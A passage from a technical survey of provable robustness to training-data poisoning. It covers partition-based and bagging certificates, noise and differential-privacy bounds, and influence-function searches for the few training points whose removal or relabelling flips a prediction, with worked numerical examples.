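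The main experiments used infinitely wide networks as base models, because kernel methods can compute their costs efficiently. For more than two classes, these methods give only lower and upper bounds on each cost, but the resulting bounds on the radius were nearly equal. The table shows the median radius among correctly classified test images for one type of base model with strong regularisation.

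| Dataset | Parts | Highest radius DPA's formula allows | Median radius with EnsembleCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 82 |

Using knowledge of the base models raises the median radius at least fortyfold when there are few parts. As the number of parts grows, each base model has fewer labels to learn from, until a single change really can flip its vote. EnsembleCert then gives the same result as DPA's formula.

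These figures are no better than the best earlier ones. Levine and Feizi's label variant, which used different base models, had a median radius of 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Fewer parts are not always better. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that more parts increased the median radius when regularisation was weak, and that the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10 with another type of base model.

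EnsembleCert can also use certificates from other methods. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an interval method like AGT to compute lower bounds on the number of training-data changes needed to flip each model's vote. The resulting certificate is sound but no longer exact, though it still improved on DPA's formula when there were few parts.

The most surprising result was that, in several tests, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same type. For ones and sevens, the single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at the budget where the best ensemble, which had ten parts, fell to zero. Partitioning makes stability easy to prove, but a learner that already has an exact certificate may be more stable without partitioning.

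### Labels and links in a graph

In a network of scientific papers, an attacker could change the papers' labels, the citation links between them, or both. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend DPA to this case. They point out that DPA's proof holds even when training points are related, as long as the part each label or link goes to doesn't depend on anything else the attacker can change.

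They assume that the attacker can't change the papers' features, such as the words they contain. They hash a paper's features to choose the part that gets its label. For a link, they hash the features of both papers in each order and add the results, so the order doesn't matter. The certified radius is the same as for DPA, and each changed label, added link or deleted link counts as one change toward that radius.

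Plain partitioning works badly on graphs because they often have few labels and few links. The version of Cora-ML that Gosch and colleagues used has 2,810 papers in seven subjects, with 843 labels for training. Splitting these labels into 80 parts gave each base model about ten, and the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single graph network trained on all the labels.

Splitting a graph into more parts also leaves fewer links in each. An ordinary network that ignores links is 74% accurate on Cora-ML, and no change to the links can affect it. A certificate against link changes is therefore useful only while certified accuracy stays above 74%. With plain partitioning, even accuracy on unaltered data dropped below this level at about 30 parts, where the radius can't exceed 15.

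The solution of Gosch and colleagues is to let each base model create extra training data from its own part. When labels are scarce, this happens in two stages:

1. A simple procedure spreads the part's labels along the links to neighbouring papers. The 50 most confident guesses for each subject become additional training labels.
2. A graph network trains on the enlarged set and labels more papers, and again the 50 most confident predictions for each subject become training labels. The final base model trains on all of these.

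When links are scarce, a first network trains on the part's links and predicts every paper's subject. The method then adds links between papers that the network confidently places in the same subject, and trains a second network on the expanded set of links. Some of the predicted labels and added links will be wrong, but the certificate still holds because they depend only on the base model's own part and on data the attacker can't change. One altered label or link therefore still affects at most one vote.

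This made it practical to use many more parts. Gosch and colleagues used up to 800 parts for links, which raises the highest possible radius from about 15 to 400. With 40 parts and a recent type of graph network, the extra labels raised certified accuracy on Cora-ML from 20% to over 70%.

Accuracy on unaltered data was about 80% when only labels could change and 76% when only links could. Networks that ignore links, and so can't be affected by changes to them, reached 68% to 74% on the four main datasets, so certificates against link changes offer little benefit. When both labels and links could change, accuracy was about 67%. The smaller graphs could then be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions had a certificate against even one change.

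The method also relies on linked papers tending to have the same subject, so it works poorly on graphs where they don't. Certificates against label changes remained practical on a graph of 169,343 papers, but inventing links for a graph that size took too much computation.

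## Random subsets, random noise and differential privacy

Deep Partition Aggregation keeps randomness out of training, so that training on an unchanged part of the data always produces the same vote. Adding randomness to training can also make stability provable. A bank could train each base model on a random sample of its loan records, or on records with random noise added, and predict the label that such a model is most likely to choose. Let p_A be the probability that a random training run produces a model that predicts A for the test input x, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up, B. The prediction is stable if A remains the most likely label on every dataset in the perturbation family.

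The bank uses sampling only to estimate p_A and p_B on the data it already has. A mathematical argument covers the altered datasets by showing that a small change to the training data can shift these probabilities only a little. Sampling is therefore sound here, even though randomly retraining an ordinary learner cannot rule out rare worst cases. The certificate applies only to the majority vote over all possible random runs.

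### Voting over random samples

In bagging, each base model trains on k random draws from the N training points. The same point can come up more than once. Suppose an attacker replaces r points. One draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/N, so the probability that a sample contains at least one replaced point is

δ = 1 − (1 − r/N)ᵏ.

To compare the original and altered datasets, imagine drawing the same positions from both. Samples without a replaced point are identical, so the base models trained on them vote the same way. Only a share δ of the samples can differ. In the worst case, every one of these gave a vote for A before and gives a vote for B now, so p_A falls by δ and p_B rises by δ. A still wins if

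p_A − p_B > 2δ.

For example, with 50,000 training points, 500 draws per model and ten replaced points, δ is about 0.095. The prediction is stable if A's share of the vote exceeds B's by more than 0.19, so a 60% to 40% vote is enough.

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derive the same condition for replacements, apart from a negligible rounding term. They also prove that no better condition is possible without assumptions about the base learner. For any larger r, some base learner gives the same vote probabilities on the original data, but the predicted label loses its majority or ties on an altered dataset.

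The condition is easier to meet if the attacker can only remove points. All samples that avoid the removed points are equally likely, so removal can take votes from A but can't create new ones for B. The lead then has to exceed δ instead of 2δ. Inserted points can create votes for B, but they leave the original points available to draw. The table gives Jia and colleagues' conditions for each case, with N = 50,000 and k = 500.

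| Change | Lead must exceed | Lead needed for r = 10 | Certified radius with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r points removed | 1 − (1 − r/N)ᵏ | 0.095 | 69 |
| r points inserted | (1 + r/N)ᵏ − 1 | 0.105 | 40 |
| r points replaced | 2 − 2(1 − r/N)ᵏ | 0.190 | 28 |

As in DPA, the proof assumes that one altered point can reverse a base model's vote. Smaller samples are less likely to contain an altered point, so they increase the certified radius, but they also make the base models less accurate.

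### What a finite number of models can prove

There are Nᵏ possible sequences of draws, too many to compute p_A exactly. Jia and colleagues train M base models, count their votes, and use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the counts into bounds. For a permitted error probability q, the lower bound on p_A is the value at which A would have probability q of getting at least as many votes as it did. The upper bound on p_B is the value at which B would have probability q of getting no more votes than it did.

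The calculation is simple if all M models vote for A. The chance of this is p_Aᴹ, so the lower bound is the M-th root of q. Jia and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.001 for a whole test set. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, they divide it by 100,000, which gives q = 10⁻⁸. The same base models can then serve for every image. For the example with N = 50,000 and k = 500, a unanimous vote gives these certificates against replacements:

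| Models trained | Proven lead of A | Largest possible certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.664 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.963 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 68 |
| No limit | 1 | 69 |

With fewer than 28 models, even a unanimous vote can't be certified against a single replacement. More models help most when the vote is close. If 600 of 1,000 models vote for A and 300 for B, the bounds guarantee only that p_A is at least about 0.51 and p_B at most about 0.39, which gives a radius of 6. The radius would be 16 if the observed lead of 0.3 were exact.

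The error probability of 0.001 means that all the certificates are correct with probability at least 99.9%. DPA has no such uncertainty, because it trains every base model and counts all the votes. Bagging's certificate also applies to the vote over all possible samples, so if an attack leaves A only slightly ahead of B, a bank that trains 1,000 new models on the altered data could still count more votes for B by chance.

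An attacker who knows which samples the bank will draw can do more damage to a finite ensemble. With 1,000 samples of 500 points from a set of 50,000, an average point appears in about ten samples, but over a hundred points appear in at least 20, and altering those would affect the most base models. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) choose the samples deterministically, using hashes, which limits how many base models each point can affect. They report that this makes bagging more robust with almost no drawback.

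Chen and colleagues also certify many predictions jointly, using an integer program to find the largest number of them that a single attack could change. This can give a stronger guarantee for a test set than certifying each prediction separately, as with the joint certificates for nearest neighbours and graph networks.

### Bagging on image data

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 base models, each on 100 draws from MNIST's 60,000 training images. They certified 91.1% of test images as correct and stable when an attacker could replace, insert or delete any 100 training images. Here δ is 0.154, so each certified test image needed a proven lead of more than 0.307.

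As expected, larger samples gave higher accuracy on unaltered data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of altered images grew. If all 1,000 models agree on an MNIST image, the certified radius is about 390 with 100 draws per model and about 1,300 with 30 draws.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy improved significantly when the base models used features from Inception-v3, a network trained earlier on the ImageNet photo collection. The certificate is then valid only if the earlier training data were clean, as with the CLIP features in the nearest-neighbour tests.

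Jia and colleagues used 13,007 images of ones and sevens to compare bagging with two older certification methods, one based on random changes to the data and the other on differential privacy. With 50 altered images, bagging's certified accuracy was 96.95%, while the other two methods certified nothing. Bagging was also faster because each base model trained on 50 draws, whereas the other methods trained 1,000 models on the full dataset.

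### Adding noise to labels and features

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. Researchers first used it against adversarial examples, where the input is an image to classify. To prove that a prediction is stable under changes to the training data, they treat the whole training set as the input.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied this idea to labels in 2020. Their learner keeps every training point but flips labels at random before training. If there are two classes and each label flips with probability 0.4, a record labelled "repaid" has a 60% chance of entering training as "repaid" and a 40% chance of entering as "defaulted". If an attacker changes the original label, these probabilities swap, which is a much smaller change than switching the label with certainty.

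Suppose 99% of the noisy datasets lead to a vote for A and 1% to a vote for B, and an attacker changes r labels. In each noisy dataset, count how many of these r records carry the attacker's label. The average count is 0.4r on the original data and 0.6r after the attack. The attack helps B most if the 1% of datasets that lead to a vote for B are those with the highest counts, because the attack increases their probability by the largest factor. In that case, their total probability rises from 1% to 49% for r = 33, so A still wins. For r = 34 it rises to 51%, so the certified radius is 33.

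This calculation requires estimating p_A and p_B by training many models on the full dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this training for linear regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the effect of random label flips directly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Rose and Oprea, describes Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula as efficient but loose.

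The method that Jia and colleagues tested on ones and sevens extends random flips from labels to features, changing each black-or-white pixel and each label with probability 0.3. Its certificate counts altered values instead of altered images, and each image has 785 values (784 pixels and a label). A guarantee against arbitrary changes to 50 images therefore has to cover 39,250 altered values, which explains why the method certified nothing at that budget.

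For features that are real numbers, RAB, a method by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023), adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training point. The proof limits the total shift, which is the square root of the sum of all squared feature changes across the dataset. A keeps its majority if

total shift < (σ/2) × (z(p_A) − z(p_B)),

where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the difference is 4.65, so with σ = 1 the total shift must be below 2.33. If the attacker moves m points by a distance of 1 each, the total shift is √m, which gives a certified radius of five points. Certifying 100 times as many points would take ten times as much noise. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1 already hides much of the image.

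### Certificates from differential privacy

Some learners add randomness to protect people's privacy, and their privacy guarantees also limit how far training-data changes can shift a prediction. In the definition that Sosnin and colleagues use, a random procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one point and any set S of outcomes,

P(outcome on A is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome on B is in S) + δ.

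Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in bagging. The consequences for stability are easy to derive when δ is zero.

1. "The trained model predicts A for x" is a set of outcomes, so replacing one training point can divide p_A by at most e^ε. It can multiply p_B by at most e^ε.
2. Replacing r points is a chain of r single replacements. After the whole chain, p_A is at least e^(−rε) times its original value, and p_B is at most e^(rε) times its original value. This property is known as group privacy.
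3. A still wins if e^(−rε) p_A > e^(rε) p_B. Taking logarithms gives

r < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε).

With ε = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the certified radius is 4. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the radius to 14, but a lower ε requires more noise in training and usually makes the model less accurate.

The number of models limits this certificate more than it limits bagging's, because the formula depends on the ratio of p_A to p_B. If 1,000 models all vote for A and q is again 10⁻⁸, the proven ratio is only 54, which gives a radius of 6 for ε = 0.3. Training a million models would raise the radius to only 18.

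In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu used differential privacy to certify a model's expected accuracy after an attack, rather than its individual predictions. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the private learner used DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that clips each point's gradient and adds random noise. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, its certified accuracy was zero when 50 images were altered. This is unsurprising because, under group privacy, 50 changes can divide a probability by as much as e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million.

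The simple formula is often very loose. Random label flips are differentially private with respect to label changes. In the earlier example, changing one label makes any noisy dataset at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely, so ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For a vote of 99% to 1%, the formula gives a radius of 5, whereas the exact calculation gave 33. The formula is loose here because it uses group privacy, which applies the full factor in the attacker's favour for every change, but only a few noisy datasets are that sensitive to all the changes at once.

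A more precise approach uses many pairs of ε and δ together. A privacy profile δ(ε) gives, for each ε, the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, prove that a prediction is stable if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

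The first term is a lower bound on A's probability after the attack, and the second is a lower bound on the total probability of all labels other than B. If they add up to more than 1, A must be more likely than B. Bagging is a special case. Its profile at ε = 0 is the probability that a sample contains an altered point, and substituting this value gives the condition p_A − p_B > 2δ again.

Profiles also make it possible to combine different kinds of randomness, such as private training and noise on the test input. Saxena and colleagues use this to certify DP-SGD against backdoor attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They get stronger certificates by analysing each combination of insertions and deletions separately, because three insertions and two deletions have a different effect from five insertions. They report better results for DP-SGD than with an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues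 (2023).

### One framework for samples and noise

Bagging gives the same certificate whether an attacker changes one pixel of an image or replaces the whole image. RAB accounts for the size of each change but trains on every altered point. Rose and Oprea combine the two methods. Their learner draws a random sample, adds noise to the sample's features and labels, trains a model, and adds noise to the test input before classifying it. The prediction is the majority vote over these random choices.

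The attacker has four limits: the number m of training points it can alter, how far each point's features can move, how much its label can change, and how far the test input can move. The attacker can't insert or delete points.

To bound the attacker's effect, Rose and Oprea measure how much the distribution of noisy training sets and test inputs can change. Let P be this distribution for the original data and Q the one for altered data. An f-divergence is

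D_f(Q‖P) = the average over P of f(Q/P),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. The choice f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If this distance is at most τ, the attack can lower p_A by at most τ and raise p_B by at most τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe.

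Computing the divergence directly is impractical because P is a mixture of Nᵏ distributions, one for each sequence of draws. Rose and Oprea group the sequences by s, the number of altered points they contain. Let P(s) be the probability of drawing s altered points, and let d(s) be an upper bound on the divergence that remains after adding noise to such a sample. They prove that

D_f(Q‖P) ≤ P(0)d(0) + P(1)d(1) + … + P(k)d(k).

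This reduces the calculation to k + 1 terms. For total variation and Gaussian noise, if each altered point moves by at most t,

d(s) = 2Φ(t√s / (2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table works through the earlier example with N = 50,000, k = 500 and ten altered points, now with t = 0.5 and σ = 0.5.

| Altered points in the sample | Probability | Remaining difference | Product |
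|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9048 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0905 | 0.383 | 0.0347 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.521 | 0.0024 |
| 3 or more | 0.0002 | 0.61 or more | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.037, so A needs a lead of 0.074 instead of the 0.19 that bagging requires. This doesn't guarantee a larger radius, because the noise also makes the base models less accurate and may shrink A's lead.

If the attacker can also move the test input by up to t_test, t√s becomes √(t²s + t_test²). The term for s = 0 is then no longer zero, even though the sample contains no altered training points. Sampling reduces the number of poisoned points used for training but doesn't affect the trigger, so only noise protects against it.

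Rose and Oprea can tighten the result by combining several divergences. They solve a small optimisation problem to find the lowest lead that A could have without violating any of the limits. The most useful divergences are the hockey-stick divergences, which average the amount by which Q exceeds β times P. They contain the same information as a privacy profile, with β = e^ε. If their exact values are known for every β, the certificate is the best that any method using only the vote probabilities can give.

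Rose and Oprea's framework includes several earlier methods as special cases. Without noise, it gives exactly Jia and colleagues' certificate for replacements. With Gaussian noise on the full dataset, it gives RAB's certificate. It also matches BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni that combines bagging with random changes to discrete features and labels. BagFlip can cover label changes only if features and labels have the same number of possible values and the same noise, whereas Rose and Oprea's framework allows the noise to be chosen separately for each.

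The comparison also showed that BagFlip's certificate may be too cautious. Its calculation in effect assumes that the base learner is given a list of which training points are in each sample, which would make an attack easier to detect in the noisy data. The actual learner doesn't get this list, so it may be more stable than the certificate indicates.

DPA also fits the framework if we imagine choosing one part at random instead of counting every part's vote. Altering r of K parts changes each vote probability by at most r/K, so the lead must exceed 2r/K, which is DPA's condition apart from ties. This version can handle insertions and deletions, and adding noise to the test input extends it to backdoor attacks.

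### When noise improves on bagging

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment, with an error probability of 0.001. Adding noise to bagging always reduced accuracy on unaltered data, so it was worthwhile only when it increased the certified radius enough to make up for the loss.

The advantage of Gaussian noise over plain bagging depended mainly on how far the attacker could move each image. On MNIST, noise gave substantially larger certificates when each altered image could move by a distance of 1, which is equivalent to turning one black pixel white or shifting all 784 pixels by about nine of 255 grey levels. At a distance of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared. Stronger noise could cover larger shifts but would make the images too hard to classify.

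Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit was on the sum of the absolute pixel changes and fewer than about 1.2% of the training images were altered. Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values, did slightly better than Gaussian noise under the same kind of limit once at least 1.5% of the images were altered.

The largest improvement over RAB was for backdoor attacks on the ones and sevens. With 2% of the training images altered, or about 260 images, the combined method still had a certified accuracy of over 45%, while RAB's guarantee was trivial at 0.5%. A sample of 100 contains only two of the 260 altered images on average, but RAB trains on all of them. If each image moves by a distance of 1, the total shift is about 16, and noise strong enough to cover it would make the images unrecognisable.

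Label noise helped only with two classes. A noisy image still contains many pixels a model can learn from, whereas each image has only one label. On MNIST's ones and sevens, strong noise on both features and labels certified predictions against changes to up to 3.5% of the training data, or about 455 images. On the ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, label noise did not improve on plain bagging.

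The method's main computational burden is training thousands of models. Rose and Oprea suggest that formulas for particular learners, like the one for linear regression, could reduce this burden, and that using known properties of the learner or dataset could strengthen the certificates. They say they don't yet understand well how to balance smaller samples against stronger noise.

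## Searching for the few training points that flip a prediction

If a bank correctly guesses which few loan records a prediction depends on, it can prove the prediction is unstable by removing them and retraining once. If the prediction doesn't flip, the bank can't conclude that it is stable, because removing another set of the same size might still flip it.

Li and colleagues' program finds sets of training points that flip a prediction, but only for nearest-neighbour models. Integer-program solvers also find them, but only for small problems. It is faster to estimate from the trained model how much each training point matters to the prediction, then try removing the points that seem to matter most.

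### Estimating the effect of one removal

Suppose the learner chooses the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over N training points plus a small penalty on large parameters. Removing point i takes its share of the loss, Lᵢ/N, out of R. If the minimum then moves to θ̂ + Δ, the gradient of what remains must be zero there:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ̂ + Δ)/N = 0.

The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, so for a small Δ the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply R curves in each direction. The second term is about gᵢ/N, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on point i at θ̂. Solving for Δ gives H⁻¹gᵢ/N. If f(x) is the model's score for the test input, removing point i therefore changes it by roughly

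∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / N.

Statisticians call this estimate an influence function. It requires no retraining, and once H is inverted, each training point takes only a few multiplications. The derivation assumes that R is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is true for regularised linear and logistic regression but generally not for neural networks.

### Adding up the estimates

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, turn these estimates into a search for a flipping set:

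1. Estimate how much removing each training point would change the predicted probability for x.
2. Sort the points, starting with those whose removal pushes the prediction hardest towards the other class.
3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until the predicted probability crosses the threshold (usually 0.5).
4. Remove the points reached so far, retrain, and see whether the prediction flips.

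In the earlier least-squares example with five pay records, the fitted line predicts $75,600 for someone with six years of experience. For least squares, the influence estimate for record i is −zᵢrᵢ, where zᵢ is the record's weight in the prediction and rᵢ is its recorded pay minus the pay on the fitted line.

| Years of experience | rᵢ | zᵢ | Estimated effect of removal | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
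| 1 | $400 | −0.4 | +$160 | +$400 |
| 2 | −$800 | −0.1 | −$80 | −$114 |
| 3 | $1,000 | 0.2 | −$200 | −$250 |
| 4 | −$1,200 | 0.5 | +$600 | +$857 |
| 5 | $600 | 0.8 | −$480 | −$1,200 |

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted income of at least $75,000. The approval flips if the prediction falls by more than $600. The search picks the five-year record and then the three-year record, for an estimated fall of $680. Retraining without them gives $73,286, so the approval does flip. But removing the five-year record alone would have been enough, since that lowers the prediction to $74,400.

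If the threshold is $74,800 instead, the negative estimates add up to only $760, and the search ends without finding a set, even though removing the five-year record would still flip the approval.

Yang and colleagues also give a refined version of the search. After finding a candidate set, it approximates the model without those points, recomputes the estimates, and looks for a smaller set within the candidate set. It repeats these steps until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 rounds on average.

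They tested both versions on logistic regression with five text datasets. The table shows the results for texts converted into numbers by BERT, a language model. Percentages are shares of all test inputs.

| Texts | Training points | Set found | Flipped, simple | Flipped, refined | Average size, simple | Average size, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
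| Student essays | 11,678 | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

The refined sets are much smaller but flip the prediction slightly less often. On tweets, about a quarter of them failed to flip it after retraining. They worked more reliably with simple word counts as features.

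The search found flipping sets for few essays, but the other predictions aren't necessarily stable up to any useful budget. Removing every training essay with the predicted label would leave only essays with the other label, so the learner would almost certainly switch its prediction. A flipping set therefore exists for nearly every essay, and the search missed most of them because the estimates never added up to the threshold.

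For many test inputs, removing a few dozen training points flipped the prediction, even when the model was confident. One film review was wrongly classified as negative because of a single negative training review that also mentioned sex and drugs. Like Gupta and colleagues, Yang and colleagues suggest using these sets of points to contest decisions. They caution that several different sets may flip the same prediction, and that a person still has to judge whether the points in a set are wrong or irrelevant.

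### Changing labels instead

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) introduces IP-Relabel, the method that Gupta and colleagues compared with their own bounds. IP-Relabel uses the same search but estimates the effect of changing a label, replacing gᵢ with the difference between the gradients for the old and new labels.

In logistic regression, gᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where yᵢ is the label (0 or 1) and pᵢ is the model's probability of label 1. For a training point with label 1 and pᵢ = 0.9, gᵢ is −0.1xᵢ. Removing the point takes away this term. Changing its label to 0 turns the term into 0.9xᵢ, a change of xᵢ, so the estimated effect is ten times as large. This explains why relabelling usually takes fewer changes. Relabelling sets averaged 67 points for loans, 139 for film reviews and 49 for hate speech, compared with 440, 637 and 412 for the refined removal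 search.

The experiments show that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points is enough to flip the prediction for many test inputs. The abstract claims this is always possible, but the experiments don't support that, and the results section says "usually". The search found no set of points to relabel for 39% of loan applicants and about a quarter of essays. Retraining confirmed a flip for 39% to 87% of test inputs, depending on the task and features. On film reviews, the average set was about 2% of the training data, so some sets must have been larger.

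Yang, Xu and Yu also found that the size of the flipping set can reveal label errors that barely affect accuracy. As they mislabelled more of the training points, up to 30%, the sets became clearly smaller but accuracy hardly fell. In another test, they gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely marked 90% of the creditworthy X applicants as defaulters. These mislabelled applicants made up an average of 60% of the flipping set when the model misclassified an X applicant, compared with 23% when it misclassified a Y applicant.

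### Testing economic findings

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) used the same sort-and-add search earlier in economics. Their paper, *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, tested whether dropping a little data could overturn a study's conclusion. Small parts of a sample are often missing anyway, because surveyors can't find people or their answers get lost. Broderick and colleagues reversed several prominent findings by removing less than 1% of the data. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) recount in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that removing 15 of more than 16,500 households from one microcredit study produced a statistically significant effect of the opposite sign.

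A conclusion in economics often depends on the sign of one regression coefficient, such as the effect of a loan on profits. A coefficient is the amount by which the prediction changes when one feature rises by one unit, so a method that bounds a weighted sum of coefficients can handle both coefficients and predictions.

Rerunning the analysis without the chosen points gives a firm lower limit on the worst possible change. The estimate is less dependable. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the test to studies of gene activity, notes that the estimate is most accurate when the removed set is small, because it extrapolates from the full dataset.

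### When influential points hide

In the pay example, the estimate for the five-year record was too small by a factor of 2.5. Hu and colleagues trace this kind of error to leverage, a point's pull on its own fitted value. For least squares, the true effect of removing one point is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. The five-year record has a leverage of 0.6 and the four-year record has a leverage of 0.3, so the estimates understate the five-year record's effect more. As a result, the four-year record ranks as the most influential even though removing the five-year record has a larger effect.

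In an extreme example, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one outlier a million units away, which pulled the slope up to nearly 1. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual and influence estimate are both almost zero. The search therefore removed an ordinary point and the slope stayed positive, although removing the outlier would have made it negative.

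Correcting for leverage solves this problem, but the search can still fail when outliers are clustered. In a second example, ten outliers sit together, away from 1,000 other points. The slope is 0.52 with them and −0.99 without them. As with the duplicate loan applications, removing one outlier has only a modest effect, even when that effect is calculated exactly, because the others remain. Statisticians call this masking. The search for the ten most influential points returned a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing them didn't change the slope's sign.

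For least squares, an exact formula shows what the sum of single effects leaves out. To get the true effect of removing a set S, one has to multiply the residuals of its points by

(I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + …

before applying the weights zᵢ. The diagonal of the matrix M holds each removed point's leverage, and the other entries hold the cross-leverages, which measure how strongly one removed point's label affects the fitted value at another. The influence estimate keeps only the first term, I. Adding up exact single-point effects corrects for the diagonal but still ignores the cross-leverages, which cause masking.

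### Removing points one at a time

One remedy is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, recompute every effect, and repeat. In the second example, removing each outlier increases the influence of those that remain, and this greedy search finds all ten. It takes more computation because the model must be refitted after every removal. For least squares, a shortcut gives the exact effect of removing each remaining point after each refit. Huang and colleagues report that this was the only method to pass all their tests, on both artificial and real data, and that it ran orders of magnitude faster than some competitors.

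They looked only for sets of at most 1% of the data, and greedy search can fail badly on larger ones. Moitra and Rohatgi (*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, 2022) found such a case in a well-known dataset of 506 census tracts around Boston. They studied how house prices depend on zoning for large lots, controlling for crime. The greedy search removed 90% of the tracts before the effect disappeared, but removing 27% was enough. Those 27% were the only tracts with any such zoning, so without them the data contain no information about its effect.

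Greedy search can't undo an early choice. Hu and colleagues show that if the most influential single point isn't part of the most influential pair, the search picks that point anyway and misses the pair. They also prove that when two points cancel each other's effects, refitting the model between picks finds the most influential pair, provided the pair includes the most influential single point.

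### Learning from many retrainings

Influence estimates have an additional problem for neural networks, because training has no unique best solution to extrapolate from. Hu and colleagues averaged the estimates over five small networks trained on MNIST with different seeds. At every set size tested, updating the estimates after removals changed the network's output more than using a single ranking did. They measured how far the output moved, not how often a prediction flipped.

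*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In its tests, small networks trained only on subsets of 500 to 5,000 images chosen by influence did worse on new images than networks trained on randomly chosen subsets, partly because the chosen images left out entire classes. Choosing which points to keep is a different task from finding a few to remove, but it also depends on predicting the joint effect of many points.

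Datamodels, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, replace the derivative with actual retraining. As Yang, Jain and Wallace describe them, one trains the learner many times on different subsets of the data and then fits a second model that predicts the score for x from the subset. In the simplest version, this second model is a sum,

score for x ≈ a + (the sum of wᵢ over the points in the subset),

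and the points with the largest weights in favour of the current prediction are the first candidates for removal. This works with any learner, but the many retrainings make it far slower than influence functions.

Averaging over subsets can reveal points that leave-one-out retraining misses. Suppose the score is 1 if the training data contain at least one of two duplicate records, and 0 otherwise. If each random subset includes each record with probability one half, a duplicate changes the score whenever the other is absent, so its weight is 0.5. The two weights add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both. With ten duplicates, however, each weight is only about 0.002, and their total of about 0.02 is far less than the change of 1 from removing all ten.

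The linear datamodelling score, a popular measure of how well such methods work, also relies on the assumption that the effects of training points add up. Hu and colleagues question whether a high score means that a method is good or only that it relies on the same assumption.

### Proving that no smaller set exists

Researchers sometimes mistake the set they found for the smallest one that changes the result. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found two published examples. A study of incarceration in the American South stated that at least 19% of its data would have to be removed to change its result, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of under 6% that was enough. For a study of democracy and reported economic growth, the stated figure was 5%, and they found a set of about 3%.

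For least squares, several methods also give provable lower bounds on how many points must be removed to flip the result. Moitra and Rohatgi allow points to be partly removed, for example by 30%. This can only make flipping easier, so their lower bounds also hold when points must be removed whole. Once the regression coefficients are fixed, finding the smallest fractional removal that produces them is a linear program. The method divides the possible coefficients into small regions and bounds the smallest removal in each.

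In the Boston data, removing 38 to 40 tracts eliminated the effect of large-lot zoning, with controls for house size and highway access. The proven lower bound was 22.4, so at least 23 whole tracts must be removed. In 116 of 156 regressions with two features, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that, under a standard conjecture about computation, the exponent in any exact algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

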